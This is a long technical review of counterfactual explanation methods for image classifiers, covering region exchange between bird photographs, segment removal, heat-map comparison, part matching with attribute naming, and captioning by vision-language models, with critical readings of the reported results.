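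Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, relates adversarial examples to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald found so far is as grue as it is green, yet people predict that emeralds will still be green after that time. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice some similarities and ignore others. Buckner suggests that networks may have found properties that are just as good for prediction but that people overlook. These properties could instead be artifacts of the method, like lens flare in a photograph, which can be useful for prediction but isn't part of the scene. He argues that researchers need a theory of such artifacts before they can tell the two apart.

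However, the formal definition of a non-robust feature concerns only which changes destroy a correlation, and doesn't mention people. Ilyas and colleagues infer that brittle features are incomprehensible, but a fine stripe in a bird's plumage could have a name and still be easy to erase with a small edit. Whether the invisible patterns are related to nameable ones is therefore an empirical question.

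### What later experiments found

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many of these patterns are small pieces of nameable things, such as part of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they trained classifiers on invisible edits, then tested them on images rebuilt so that only a robust classifier's features predicted the class. If the features in the edits were unrelated to the robust classifier's features, the trained classifiers should have done no better than chance.

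With randomly chosen labels, accuracy was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, about twice the chance level, and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. The fixed rule is a stricter control, because any visible features that the classifier picks up should lower its accuracy. Under that rule, accuracy was 22% to 24% on ImageNet but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. So there is some connection, and it is clearer on ImageNet. The noses and whiskers are illustrations, though, and the experiment didn't identify any pattern as a nose or whiskers.

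Under their superposition hypothesis, Gorton and Lewis suggest that classifiers can learn from mislabelled adversarial pictures because the edits contain overlapping traces of many useful features. If so, an invisible edit might in principle have a description, but it would be a long list of tiny changes to unrelated things. They looked for evidence in real networks using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to describe a classifier's internal activity with only a few features at a time. Given the same number of features, these descriptions were more accurate for more robust classifiers. This fits the idea that robust classifiers overlap their features less, but the evidence is indirect, and Elimadi lists as an open question whether less overlap makes real robust networks easier to interpret.

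The predictive patterns may also be less general than they first appeared. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) took non-robust features from a classifier trained on labelled pictures and tested whether they were useful for three other kinds of training, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, remove noise, or match different versions of the same picture. For each method, they divided the accuracy from the altered pictures by the accuracy from the originals. The worst ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small pictures, the worst ratios were 0.134 and 0.672.

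Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This makes them less interesting as facts about cats, but an explanation of a classifier trained on labels still has to account for them, because the classifier uses them.

The smallest edits may not use predictive patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the mislabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then asked whether an edit that fools one network also affects four others of the same design, trained the same way from different random starting points. An edit that uses a real pattern in the data should affect them all, so one that affects only its target probably exploits a flaw specific to that network.

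Crawford and colleagues compared each edit's effect on the four networks' output with the usual difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. When the attack could change each input by at most one colour level, 64% of the successful edits had an effect less than a tenth the size of that difference. At eight levels, 0.2% did. They also made edits designed to fool one network and leave the others alone. About 86% of these edited pictures went back to their original label after small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial pictures kept their new label.

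The smaller an edit is, the more likely it is to depend on one network's quirks, which is a problem for a method that looks for the smallest edit. An easy check is to train a few more networks and see whether the edit changes their predictions in the same way. An edit that fails this check still accurately explains the network it came from, but there is little point in looking for a bird feature that it represents.

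### Finding meaning in the hidden layers, or conceding defeat

Browne and Swift consider giving deep networks only inputs that already have meaning, as a lender's program has. They note that this would give up the main advantage of deep learning, which is that it can work from raw data. That leaves two options. Researchers can find meaning in the hidden layers, the stages of computation between the pixels and the scores, or they can concede defeat. (Changing the training, as Ilyas and colleagues recommend, is a further option that Browne and Swift don't discuss.)

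To show what a successful explanation would look like, Browne and Swift invent a hidden neuron, number 41435, that generally activates for hubcaps. The classifier labelled an image "building" when this neuron's value was 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" at 0.87. This explanation has the same form as the loan statement, with a hidden quantity in place of income. Their evidence from real neurons in 2020 was mixed. One neuron responded to many kinds of sports ball, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars.

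Walid Saba, replying in Communications of the ACM, recommends conceding defeat. His argument draws on a 1988 critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn:

- There can be no explanation without semantics.
- There can be no semantics unless one can take a combination apart again into its components.
- Neural networks combine numbers in a way that nobody can reverse.

He concludes that no one can ever explain a deep network. To illustrate the third premise, he supposes that neuron 41435 has just two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. Infinitely many combinations of these four numbers give an output of 0.87, so no one can work them out from the output alone.

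Different weights and inputs can produce the same output, but someone explaining a decision can also read the weights, which are fixed after training, and the inputs for the given image. If the weights are 1.2 and 0.3 and the inputs are 0.5 and 0.9, the contributions are 0.60 and 0.27. Similarly, a £12 bill could come from items priced at £5 and £7 or at £4 and £8, and a shop can still explain it by listing the items.

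The second premise is also doubtful. Many different arrangements of molecules give the same thermometer reading, yet the reading is meaningful because it reliably correlates with temperature. Browne and Swift required only this kind of reliable correlation. Saba also grants that a group of hidden units together usually represents some noticeable feature, such as a cat's whiskers. This is most of what Browne and Swift's first option needs, since it doesn't require a single neuron to carry the meaning.

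His example does show that the hubcap explanation is incomplete, because it specifies a new value for the neuron without specifying how the photograph would have to change to produce it. Many different pictures could raise the neuron to 0.87, and some of them may contain no hubcap.

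## Exchanging regions between two images

Like the hubcap explanation, the method of Goyal and colleagues changes hidden quantities, but it copies the new values from a distractor image, a real photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Each new value comes from a particular place in that photograph, so a viewer can look there to see what the bird has. They chose this method because they thought searching over pixels directly was unlikely to give interpretable results.

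### The minimum-edit problem

The classifier consists of a feature extractor f and a decision network g. For an image I, f(I) is a table with one row for each of the 49 feature map cells, and g turns the table into a log-probability for each class.

Let I be the query image, with predicted class c, and I′ the distractor image, with predicted class c′. The edited feature map is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

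- The gate vector a has one entry per cell. An entry of 1 replaces the query image's cell, and an entry of 0 keeps it.
- The matrix P rearranges the rows of f(I′), so that any cell of the distractor image can go to any position in the query image. Each row and each column of P contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros.
- The symbol ∘ multiplies each row of a table by the matching entry of a vector.

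Suppose the grid has only four cells, with rows q₁ to q₄ for the query image and d₁ to d₄ for the distractor image. If a is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the second row of P has its 1 in the third column, the edited map is (q₁, d₃, q₃, q₄). The third cell of the distractor image has replaced the second cell of the query image.

Setting every entry of a to 1 would always change the answer, but only by replacing one photograph with the other. Goyal and colleagues therefore look for the a with the fewest 1s for which g outputs c′, and call this the minimum-edit counterfactual problem. They measure the size of an edit with an L0 distance that counts changed cells instead of pixels and ignores how much the 512 numbers in a cell change. The one-pixel attack also kept a count as low as possible, but it could use any colour. Here the new numbers must come from a real photograph of the target class, although they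 may be placed where they would never occur in a real bird.

### The greedy search and its continuous version

An exchange pairs one of 49 query cells with one of 49 distractor cells, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 candidates. There are about 2.8 million ways to make two exchanges and about 440 trillion ways to make five, so checking every combination is infeasible.

Goyal and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It tries all 2,401 exchanges, keeps the one that most increases the log-probability of c′, and searches again from the edited map, leaving out exchanges it has already made. It stops when c′ scores higher than c. Five rounds take about 12,000 runs of g, but f processes each photograph only once, because the exchanges are made in its output.

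The problem is to find the smallest edit, but the greedy search finds a small edit that is not necessarily the smallest. If a distinctive beak lies across two cells, replacing either half might do very little, while replacing both would change the answer. A search that evaluates one exchange at a time could miss that pair and return three other cells instead.

The cost also grows quickly with the grid. A 14 by 14 grid has 38,416 possible exchanges per round. For larger grids, Goyal and colleagues offer a continuous relaxation, which allows fractions where the original problem allows only 0 and 1. The entries of a become non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and so do the entries in each row of P. Cell i of the edited map is then a blend:

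(1 − aᵢ) · qᵢ + aᵢ · (Pᵢ₁d₁ + Pᵢ₂d₂ + …)

Because small changes to the fractions now produce small changes in the score, gradient descent can adjust them. A penalty on spread-out fractions pushes nearly all the weight onto one query cell and one distractor cell. On the bird photographs, this version found the same exchange as the full search in 80% of cases, and the target class's probability averaged 92% of what the full search achieved. The example pictures all come from the full search.

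### An edit to the feature map, not to the photograph

Next to each pair of marked photographs, Goyal and colleagues show a composite, with the marked region of the distractor image pasted onto the query image. The composite is only an illustration. The edit itself consists of rows of numbers that go straight into g, so the classifier never processes the composite. In one example, the search seems to have correctly found that the bird's neck needed another colour, but the composite looks poor because the two birds are posed differently.

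The marked squares are approximate too. Neighbouring cells in the bird classifier, a standard network called VGG-16, have centres 32 pixels apart, so it is natural to think of a cell as a 32-pixel square. In fact each cell depends on a much larger area, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width:

r = 1 + the sum over layers of (k − 1) · S

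k is the width of the window that the layer slides over its input, and S is the factor by which earlier layers have shrunk the picture. Up to the 7 by 7 map, VGG-16 has thirteen layers with windows of width 3, which contribute 180 pixels, and five layers with windows of width 2, which contribute 31. Adding the single pixel the calculation starts from gives a total of 212 pixels, in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

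This overstates the problem. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a pixel's influence falls off in a bell curve from the centre of the area, so only a fraction of the theoretical area has real influence. A mark on the beak is therefore a reasonable guide to where the numbers came from. But a copied beak cell may carry traces of the other bird's face or background, and the cells around it still contain numbers computed partly from the old beak, so there may be no possible photograph that would produce the edited map.

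An exchange thus shows only how g responds to the copied numbers, and the whole classifier might respond differently to a bird with that beak. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, report an experiment that suggests the difference can be large. They worked with vision transformers, in which every region of an image can influence every other, but built a classifier that encodes each of six bird parts separately. They compared it with a version that had the same parts but let information flow between them. In 1,040 edits, they replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a bird of the classifier's second-choice species.

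The answer changed to the other species in 17.2% of the edits when the new part was encoded separately, but in only 5.7% when it was recomputed together with the rest of the original bird. In the second case, the new part still favoured the original species in 86% of the edits. Goyal and colleagues copy numbers that the network has already computed and don't recompute them in their new surroundings. VGG-16 mixes information less widely than a transformer, so the effect there may be smaller, but some of its exchanges might also fail if the network processed the whole altered bird.

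### What the exchanges found on birds

Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on images where they knew the right answer. In artificial pictures with a single circle, square or triangle somewhere on a 3 by 3 grid, the search always found the correct cell in both pictures. With handwritten digits, it needed 2.67 exchanges on average, and the composites are easy to read. One adds a stroke on the left of a digit to make a recognisable 4.

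The harder test used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species on which people have marked body parts such as the beak, nape and tail. The classifier labelled 79.4% of the test photographs correctly. Changing its answer took an average of 5.3 exchanges (about 11% of the cells) when the target species had similar annotated attributes, and 7.4 (about 15%) when the species was chosen at random. The bird examples show only the first exchange, which usually made the target species more probable without changing the classifier's answer.

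The first exchange depends more on the target species than on the distractor photograph, as it should in a contrastive explanation. When Goyal and colleagues changed the photograph but kept the species, the search selected the same query cell 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the species.

They also compared the chosen regions with the annotations:

| Measure | Share of cases |
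|---|---|
| Regions in both photographs lie inside the bird | 97% |
| Region in the query image is near a marked body part | 75% |
| Region in the distractor image is near a marked body part | 80% |
| Both regions show the same body part | 20% |

The 97% is good evidence that the exchanges mostly concern the bird and not the scenery. The next two figures are harder to judge because CUB marks up to 15 points on each bird and the grid has only 49 cells. Even a randomly chosen cell on the bird would often be near a marked point, and Goyal and colleagues do not report how often.

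They take the 20% as a sign that the network has learned about body parts without being taught them, but it seems at least as much a sign of trouble. If 75% of the query regions and 80% of the distractor regions are near a marked part, both must be near one in at least 55% of exchanges. Even among those, the parts match in at most 36% of cases, so the replacement of a head with legs was not a rare exception. The formula does nothing to favor replacing a head with another head, because P can move any cell to any position and the search uses only the score.

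### Where the word "plumage" comes from

Goyal and colleagues list several successes, in which the marked regions show head plumage, yellow spots on a wing, or the colour and texture of wings. A birdwatcher might well use these features to tell the two species apart. Their paper also describes a red-winged blackbird that the classifier had labelled as a bronzed cowbird. The red patch on its wing was hard to see in that photograph. When they searched for an edit towards the correct species, the method copied in a red patch from another photograph, which suggests that the classifier had not detected the original patch.

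The search outputs only a pair of positions in two grids. As with the auklet's beak, people looking at the pictures supplied the words "plumage" and "red patch". The search locates the change reasonably well, but it can't single out the redness because it copies all 512 of the cell's numbers together, and those numbers also contain information about the wing's texture, its outline and perhaps the branch behind it.

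Later work has kept the formula but restricted the exchanges. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) favours exchanges between cells that show the same body part. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) allows only cells that lie on the object, which a separate segmentation program outlines in advance. If a bird covers 20 cells in each photograph, this leaves 400 possible exchanges per round instead of 2,401. The method also starts with the cells that contributed most to the original answer.

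Zhang and colleagues argue that exchanging background regions confuses people, and this is surely true of someone trying to learn about birds. But restricting the search to the bird has a serious drawback for developers, because they can't then discover from it that the classifier relies on the water behind the bird.

### Removing regions instead of replacing them

Copying regions requires photographs of the target class, which are not always available. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, need only the query image and the classifier's scores. They divide the photograph into segments, patches of similar pixels, and look for a set of segments whose removal changes the answer. The set must be irreducible, meaning that removing only some of its segments would leave the answer as it was. They call the result an evidence counterfactual.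 (An irreducible set isn't always the smallest one, since a different set altogether might have fewer segments.)

The search first removes each segment on its own. If no single removal changes the prediction, it takes the removal that most reduced the predicted class's score and tries removing each of the other segments as well, and so on. A second version looks for the removals that most improve the score of a chosen target class relative to the predicted class's.

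In the main example, a classifier labels a photograph as a chihuahua. The program divides the photograph into 37 segments, and removing two of them near the nose changes the label to French bulldog. Finding this pair took at least 73 runs of the classifier, 37 for single segments and 36 for pairs. When the search started from a photograph of a French bulldog, with chihuahua as the target, it also selected the nose.

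Segments follow the edges in the photograph, so they can fit a nose or a medal ribbon better than a square cell can. The edit also produces an actual picture that the classifier processes from the start, which avoids the doubts about edited feature maps. But a segment can only be "removed" by painting something else over it. Vermeire and Martens used the average colour of the photograph in some examples and a blurred copy of the segment in others. They note that black paint changes little in an already dark picture, and they expect blurring to work less well where shapes and edges matter. In the chihuahua example, they found the nose with every type of paint they tried. In general, though, the classifier's new answer may be partly due to the paint.

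A more basic limitation is that removal can only show that something present in the image counted against the target class, not what the image lacks. Painting over the chihuahua's nose doesn't show what a bulldog's nose looks like, and removing parts of an auklet can't give it a cormorant's beak.

Removal works best when the picture already contains good evidence for the target, as misclassified pictures often do. Vermeire and Martens took 2,121 misclassified photographs and searched for removals that would produce the correct label. They found one within 15 seconds for 86% of the photographs. In one, the classifier had labelled a beacon as a missile, and the search removed a patch of cloud that resembled an exhaust plume. Many of the failures involved a small computer mouse next to a large desktop computer. In one of these photographs, the classifier did not predict "mouse" even after the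 search had removed everything else.

Tomczyk and colleagues compared replacing parts with removing them, using their classifier with separately encoded parts. On 60 bird photographs, replacing one part with the second-choice species' version changed the classifier's answer to that species in 14% of cases, while removing one part changed the answer in 2%. In their best examples, the edits also resembled field marks. The answer changed from Brewer's blackbird to red-winged blackbird, for instance, when the bird was given a red-winged blackbird's wing, which has a red shoulder patch. Closely related birds usually have the same parts but differ in how those parts look, so it makes sense that replacement is more informative here.

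### Comparing heat maps

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid searching altogether. They start from heat maps, which give each cell a value for how much it contributed to some output of the network. To get this value, they multiply each number in the cell by the rate at which the output changes with it, and add up the results. They then combine three heat maps by multiplying them cell by cell:

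- one for the predicted class
- one for the target class, turned upside down by subtracting each value from the largest in the map
- one for the classifier's confidence in its answer

Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, and a cell on a bird's throat scores 0.9 for the predicted class, 0.2 for the target class and 0.8 for confidence. Its combined value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.8, or about 0.58. A cell on the back with the same confidence that scores 0.9 for both classes gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.8, or about 0.07. The back supports both species equally well, so the method selects the throat instead. Wang and Vasconcelos repeat the calculation on a photograph of the target class with the two classes reversed, and show the strongest region in each photograph side by side.

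SCOUT's result looks like one of Goyal and colleagues' explanations, but SCOUT exchanges no regions. It only locates a difference and never gives the classifier an altered input, so it offers no direct evidence that changing the marked regions would change the classifier's answer. On VGG-16 with a 14 by 14 grid, SCOUT processed 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the exhaustive search.

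Wang and Vasconcelos also report that SCOUT locates differences more accurately than the exchange method. They counted a body part as correct if its annotated attributes differed enough between the two species. With VGG-16, 84% of the parts that SCOUT marked were correct for randomly chosen species and 64% for similar ones, compared with 76% and 56% for the exchange method. The figures for random species mean little, because about 80% of all combinations of part and species pair met the threshold, so marking parts at random would do about as well. The advantage on similar species is more meaningful, but it shrank to three percentage points on another network, ResNet-50. In Vandenhende and colleagues' own comparison, SCOUT roughly tied with the exchange method on VGG-16 and did clearly worse on ResNet-50.

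In one published example, SCOUT marks the throat and bill of two albatrosses. According to the caption, the Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty albatross has a black throat and bill. This wording comes from CUB's annotations. The heat maps don't show which property of the throat mattered.

SCOUT doesn't solve the problem of mismatched parts either. Wang and Vasconcelos divided the number of parts that appeared in both marked regions by the number that appeared in either. The result was between 0.14 and 0.16 for regions the size of one cell, and rose to about 0.5 when each region covered 10% of the picture on VGG-16, or 20% on ResNet-50. But larger regions contain more parts, so they are more likely to share some, and two regions that each covered a whole bird would score close to 1 without picking out any part.

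## Matching body parts and naming their attributes

Goyal and colleagues' method does not favour replacing a head with another head. Vandenhende and colleagues added a term that does, and then a step that turns the chosen region into a phrase such as "striped wing". They kept the 7 by 7 grid of feature map cells and the greedy search that makes one exchange at a time.

### Scoring how well two cells match

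The new term comes from an auxiliary model, a second network that plays no part in classifying the bird. It turns each photograph into its own 7 by 7 grid, in which cells showing the same body part should contain similar numbers. Vandenhende and colleagues mainly use DeepCluster, a self-supervised network, or one trained on photographs without labels.

Write uᵢ for the auxiliary model's numbers in cell i of the query image, and u′ⱼ for those in cell j of the distractor image. The dot product uᵢ · u′ⱼ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the cells are similar. The next formula turns the dot products into probabilities that add up to 1 over all the distractor cells:

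match(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · u′ₖ / τ)

The constant τ is 0.1, which exaggerates the differences between dot products. Suppose a query cell shows a beak, and its dot products with three distractor cells are 0.8 for a beak, 0.5 for a wing and 0.3 for a branch. If these were the only distractor cells, the match probabilities would be about 95%, 5% and 0.6%.

At each step, the search picks the exchange with the highest value of

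log p(target class) + λ · log match(i, j)

Setting λ to 0 gives the original method. Suppose copying the other bird's wing over the beak would raise the target class's probability to 0.30, while copying the other bird's beak there would raise it only to 0.12. At λ = 0.4, the totals are −2.43 for the wing and −2.14 for the beak, so the search selects the beak, although the wing has more effect on the classifier. The search would select the wing for any λ below about 0.3. Vandenhende and colleagues chose 0.4 because larger values hardly increased the share of matching parts.

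Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search copy cells from several photographs of the target species, since any one photograph may hide the most distinctive part or show it from an awkward angle. With 20 photographs, each round has 48,020 possible exchanges instead of 2,401. Testing one exchange with the decision network takes about 120 million multiplications, according to their supplement, while comparing two cells in the auxiliary grids takes about 2,000. The program therefore ranks all the exchanges by how well their two cells match, and runs the decision network only on the best 10%.

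### What matching costs

Vandenhende and colleagues added these components one at a time, using VGG-16 and the CUB bird photographs:

| Version | Same body part in both regions | Exchanges needed | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching term | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both and the 10% filter | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

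The 8.3% is lower than the 20% Goyal and colleagues reported, probably in large part because it covers every exchange up to the one that changes the answer. For the first exchange alone, the original method scored 17.2% and the full method 39.6%.

The full method produces more matching parts and fewer exchanges than the original. The reduction in exchanges comes entirely from the extra photographs. The matching term made the edits longer, by 1.3 exchanges with one photograph and by 0.3 with several, and the shortest edits came from using several photographs without it. With dogs, the extra photographs didn't fully offset this increase. The share of matching parts rose from 3.7% to 16.4%, but the number of exchanges also rose, from 6.3 to 6.6.

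Meaning and minimality conflict because the exchange that most affects the classifier often makes no sense to a birdwatcher, and a search that avoids it needs more exchanges to change the classifier's answer. Adding photographs to the search reduces the number of exchanges needed, but it changes what "smallest" means, because the edited bird may now combine one cormorant's beak with another's wing. The choice of layer also affects the size of the edit. When Vandenhende and colleagues divided ResNet-50 at a slightly earlier layer, the average edit on CUB shrank from 8.0 exchanges to 3.2.

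The program did worse under a stricter rule that sorted the auxiliary model's cells into groups and allowed exchanges only within a group. With one photograph, this took 9.3 exchanges, and only 13.3% of them matched. Vandenhende and colleagues blame the restriction. The groups were also rough, because when they sorted DeepCluster's cells into 50 groups, only 55% of the cells showed the body part most typical of their group.

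Even with the full method, almost two-thirds of the exchanges fail the test for matching parts. Some fail only because CUB marks each part with a single point, so if a wing extends over two cells, only one counts as wing. Others are real mistakes, which tend to occur with odd-looking birds and photographs that cut off part of the bird.

### Where the correspondence comes from

The most obvious auxiliary model would be the bird classifier itself, since its own feature map already has a cell for each region. Vandenhende and colleagues tried this and several alternatives, with one distractor photograph:

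| Auxiliary model | What it learned from | Same body part |
|---|---|---|
| Bird classifier | Species labels | 10.1% |
| ImageNet classifier | Labels for general objects | 19.3% |
| MoCo | Unlabelled photographs | 18.1% |
| SWAV | Unlabelled photographs | 22.1% |
| DeepCluster | Unlabelled photographs | 22.0% |
| Part detector | Marked body parts | 22.2% |

The bird classifier's features barely improve on the 8.3% achieved with no matching term. Vandenhende and colleagues explain that the classifier has learned to tell one type of beak from another, so its features for the beaks of two species are quite different. This helps it classify birds but makes its features a poor guide to which regions correspond. They recommend self-supervised models, but the table only partly supports this, because the ImageNet classifier did slightly better than MoCo. General training seems to matter more than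 the absence of labels.

DeepCluster, which was trained without part labels, comes within 0.2 percentage points of a detector trained on the marked parts. This small gap suggests that a better auxiliary model would not help much, and that the remaining mismatches come from the test or from the compromise with the classifier's score.

The correspondence between one beak and another thus comes from outside the classifier, so the matched regions are not evidence that the classifier compares beak with beak. The classifier may still have information about parts that the dot product doesn't reveal, since a dot product mostly reflects whatever varies most between cells, which here is the species.

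Vandenhende and colleagues reply that the explanations remain faithful, because the auxiliary model only steers the search and does not affect how the network classifies the edited features. They are right that every completed edit changes the decision network's output, but many different edits would do so, and the auxiliary model helps determine which one the user sees. If the classifier responds to posture, as Goyal and colleagues suspected when legs replaced a head, the matching term steers the search away from the exchange that would have revealed it. Running the search with and without the term would help a developer notice this, because a large difference in the number of exchanges would be a warning sign.

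### From a region to a phrase

A matched pair of wings still leaves open whether the colour or the pattern mattered. To choose between them, Vandenhende and colleagues use ResNet-50, whose last stage is simple. It averages the 49 cells into one list of numbers and multiplies that list by a set of weights for each species. The procedure starts from the single best exchange:

1. A part detector, trained on CUB's marked points, lists the three likeliest parts in each of the two cells.
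2. The program looks up the attributes of those parts in a list of 77 part-attributes, such as a hooked beak or a striped wing. For each one, Vandenhende and colleagues trained a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the bird classifier's averaged features.
3. A technique called interpretable basis decomposition rewrites the weights for a species as a weighted sum of the attribute classifiers' weights. This gives each attribute an importance score.
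4. The program compares the scores before and after the exchange and reports the attribute that gained most.

The results read like instructions, such as "Add multi-color pattern to the wing" and "Remove cone shape from the beak". In one pair of birds, the wings differ visibly in both colour and pattern, and the method selects the pattern.

A simplified case with three features shows how the decomposition works. Suppose the target species has the weights (4, 1, 2), the "striped wing" classifier has (1, 0, 0), and the "yellow wing" classifier has (0, 1, 0). The species weights are then 4 times the "striped wing" weights plus 1 times the "yellow wing" weights, with (0, 0, 2) left over. If the exchange raises the three features by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, "striped wing" adds 0.4 to the species score, "yellow wing" adds 0.2, and the remainder adds 0.6. The method would report "striped wing", even though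 half of the increase came from the remainder, which neither attribute describes.

ResNet-50's averaged list has 2,048 numbers, and the attributes of a few detected parts will almost always leave some of it unexplained. Vandenhende and colleagues don't report how much. The phrase is the best available description from a fixed list, but it may describe only a small part of what changed the answer.

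### Checking the phrase against the species

To test the phrases, Vandenhende and colleagues listed the attributes that one species of each pair has and the other lacks. They counted a phrase as correct if its attribute was on this list. With their own exchanges, the top attribute was correct in 74.5% of cases. The same naming procedure scored 67.0% with Goyal and colleagues' exchanges and 46.7% with the regions that SCOUT selected.

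They call the list a proxy, and it is a loose one because it records how the species differ, not what the classifier used. A program that never consulted the classifier could score 100% by picking any attribute from the list. If a classifier relied on something that doesn't distinguish the species, a phrase that correctly reported this would count as a mistake. The test also accepts an attribute regardless of which species has it, so it doesn't check whether the edit should add or remove it.

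The cleaned-up annotations give every bird the attributes that most birds of its species have. If more than half of the crows in the collection have black wings, for example, every crow is labeled as having them. This is reasonable for describing a species, but it can be wrong for a particular photograph, such as one of a red-winged blackbird whose patch is hard to see. The 77 attributes also cover only parts with a marked location, so posture and background can never appear in a phrase.

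No accuracy figure for random guessing is available either. Many species differ in a large number of attributes, so an attribute picked at random from the detected parts might often be correct. The comparison between methods is better evidence, because the methods differed only in their exchanges. Vandenhende and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement to matching parts. But on ResNet-50, their method raised the share of first exchanges with matching parts from 11.5% to 36.1%, while the accuracy of the phrases rose by only 7.5 percentage points. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the part detector and the attribute list, which would work on many regions of a bird.

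### Sentences without edits

Researchers tried to put counterfactuals for bird classifiers into words before they tried exchanging regions between images. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, produced sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings". They considered altering the photographs but judged it too difficult to change only the colour of a wing, so they worked with text.

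Hendricks and colleagues' program first generates descriptions of birds of the other species and extracts phrases from them, such as "black wings". A second model scores how well each phrase fits the query image, and the program negates the phrase with the lowest score. The second model had to learn what is absent from a picture, but the available descriptions mention only what is present. The researchers solved this by altering the descriptions, on the assumption that a bird with a red eye can't also have a black eye.

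They counted an error whenever a phrase that was supposed to be absent appeared in people's descriptions of the photograph. The error rate was 16.3% for phrases chosen at random and 7.4% with their best model. The true error rates are probably higher, because people don't mention everything they see.

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), a companion paper with the same authors, includes the pair of birds that Goyal and colleagues later used. The program generates the explanation that the crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill. This is more specific than a square drawn around the beak, and a birdwatcher could use it immediately. But the classifier might never have used the length of the bill, and nobody tested it on an auklet with a longer one. Hendricks and colleagues write that their text "is not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process"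 of the network.

### Describing what an edit changed

A more direct approach is to measure which named properties differ between the original image and the edited one. Goldwasser and Hooker do this for photographs of faces from CelebA, a collection with 40 labels such as "glasses" and "lipstick". They train a separate predictor gₐ for each attribute a that they use, and give the attribute the score

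(gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a

For example, if the predicted probability of glasses rises from 0.1 to 0.8, glasses score 0.7. The method works with edits from any source. The scores can be averaged over many faces, with their signs adjusted for the direction of each edit. Over 100 faces, the properties most associated with looking young included makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

Attribute scores can miss an obvious change if the list of labels doesn't cover it. One edit aimed at a gender classifier removed a person's hair below the ears, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the change didn't appear among the scores. The nearest available label, "wavy hair", did appear in other gender edits, so a reader who saw only the scores could conclude that the classifier responds to waves.

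The formula also compares the two pictures without using the classifier being explained, and a longer list wouldn't solve that problem. Suppose an edit makes a woman look older by whitening her hair and removing her makeup. Both changes get high scores, even if the classifier responded only to the hair.

*Multi-Modal Counterfactual Explanations for Image Classification*, by Dams, Hinns and Martens, avoids part of this problem by choosing the words before making the edit. A segmentation model divides the photograph into labelled objects, and the program blurs them one at a time, or in combinations, until the classifier's answer changes. The labels of the blurred objects then go into a sentence. Each name refers to the same region that was edited, and counting the labels over many photographs can reveal a pattern. But the labels name whole objects, so this approach can't tell a striped wing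 from a yellow one, and the classifier may still respond to the blur itself.

### Captions from vision-language models

A fixed list is not needed if a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces free-form text, describes the difference. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. It generates many counterfactual images for one classifier and has a vision-language model caption what changed between each original and its counterfactual. A language model then takes all the captions, along with the direction in which the classifier's answer changed each time, and proposes general rules.

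Using many pairs matters because a single edit is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the classifier's answer changes, the classifier might be detecting red things, red metal things or brown things, and only more examples can show which.

Zablocki and colleagues tested the procedure on 12 classifiers, each trained to detect a simple property in computer-generated scenes, such as the presence of a yellow rubber object. The procedure ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. When the model captioned each image separately instead of describing the change, the procedure found only 4 of the rules. This is strong evidence that the edits contribute information the language model couldn't have guessed. But the captioning model had been trained on the same kind of picture, and the vocabulary of colours, shapes and materials was small.

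Natural photographs are harder. In 2025, *Hallucination at a Glance* reported that even leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did poorly at describing fine differences between similar images. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that showing a model the original beside the edited image usually helps, but the model may still miss the relevant change. Minimal edits are a difficult case because the changes are small.

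Such captions are also hard to grade. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) points out that earlier tests graded free-form descriptions by comparing them with a reference caption or by having another model judge them. It instead has models choose among options that people have checked. The Birds-to-Words collection has about 3,300 pairs of bird photographs, with human descriptions of how they differ. According to *Same or Not?* (2025), many of the differences are coarse and some of the descriptions are subjective, including one that calls a bird "more beautiful".

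### Testing the words on the classifier

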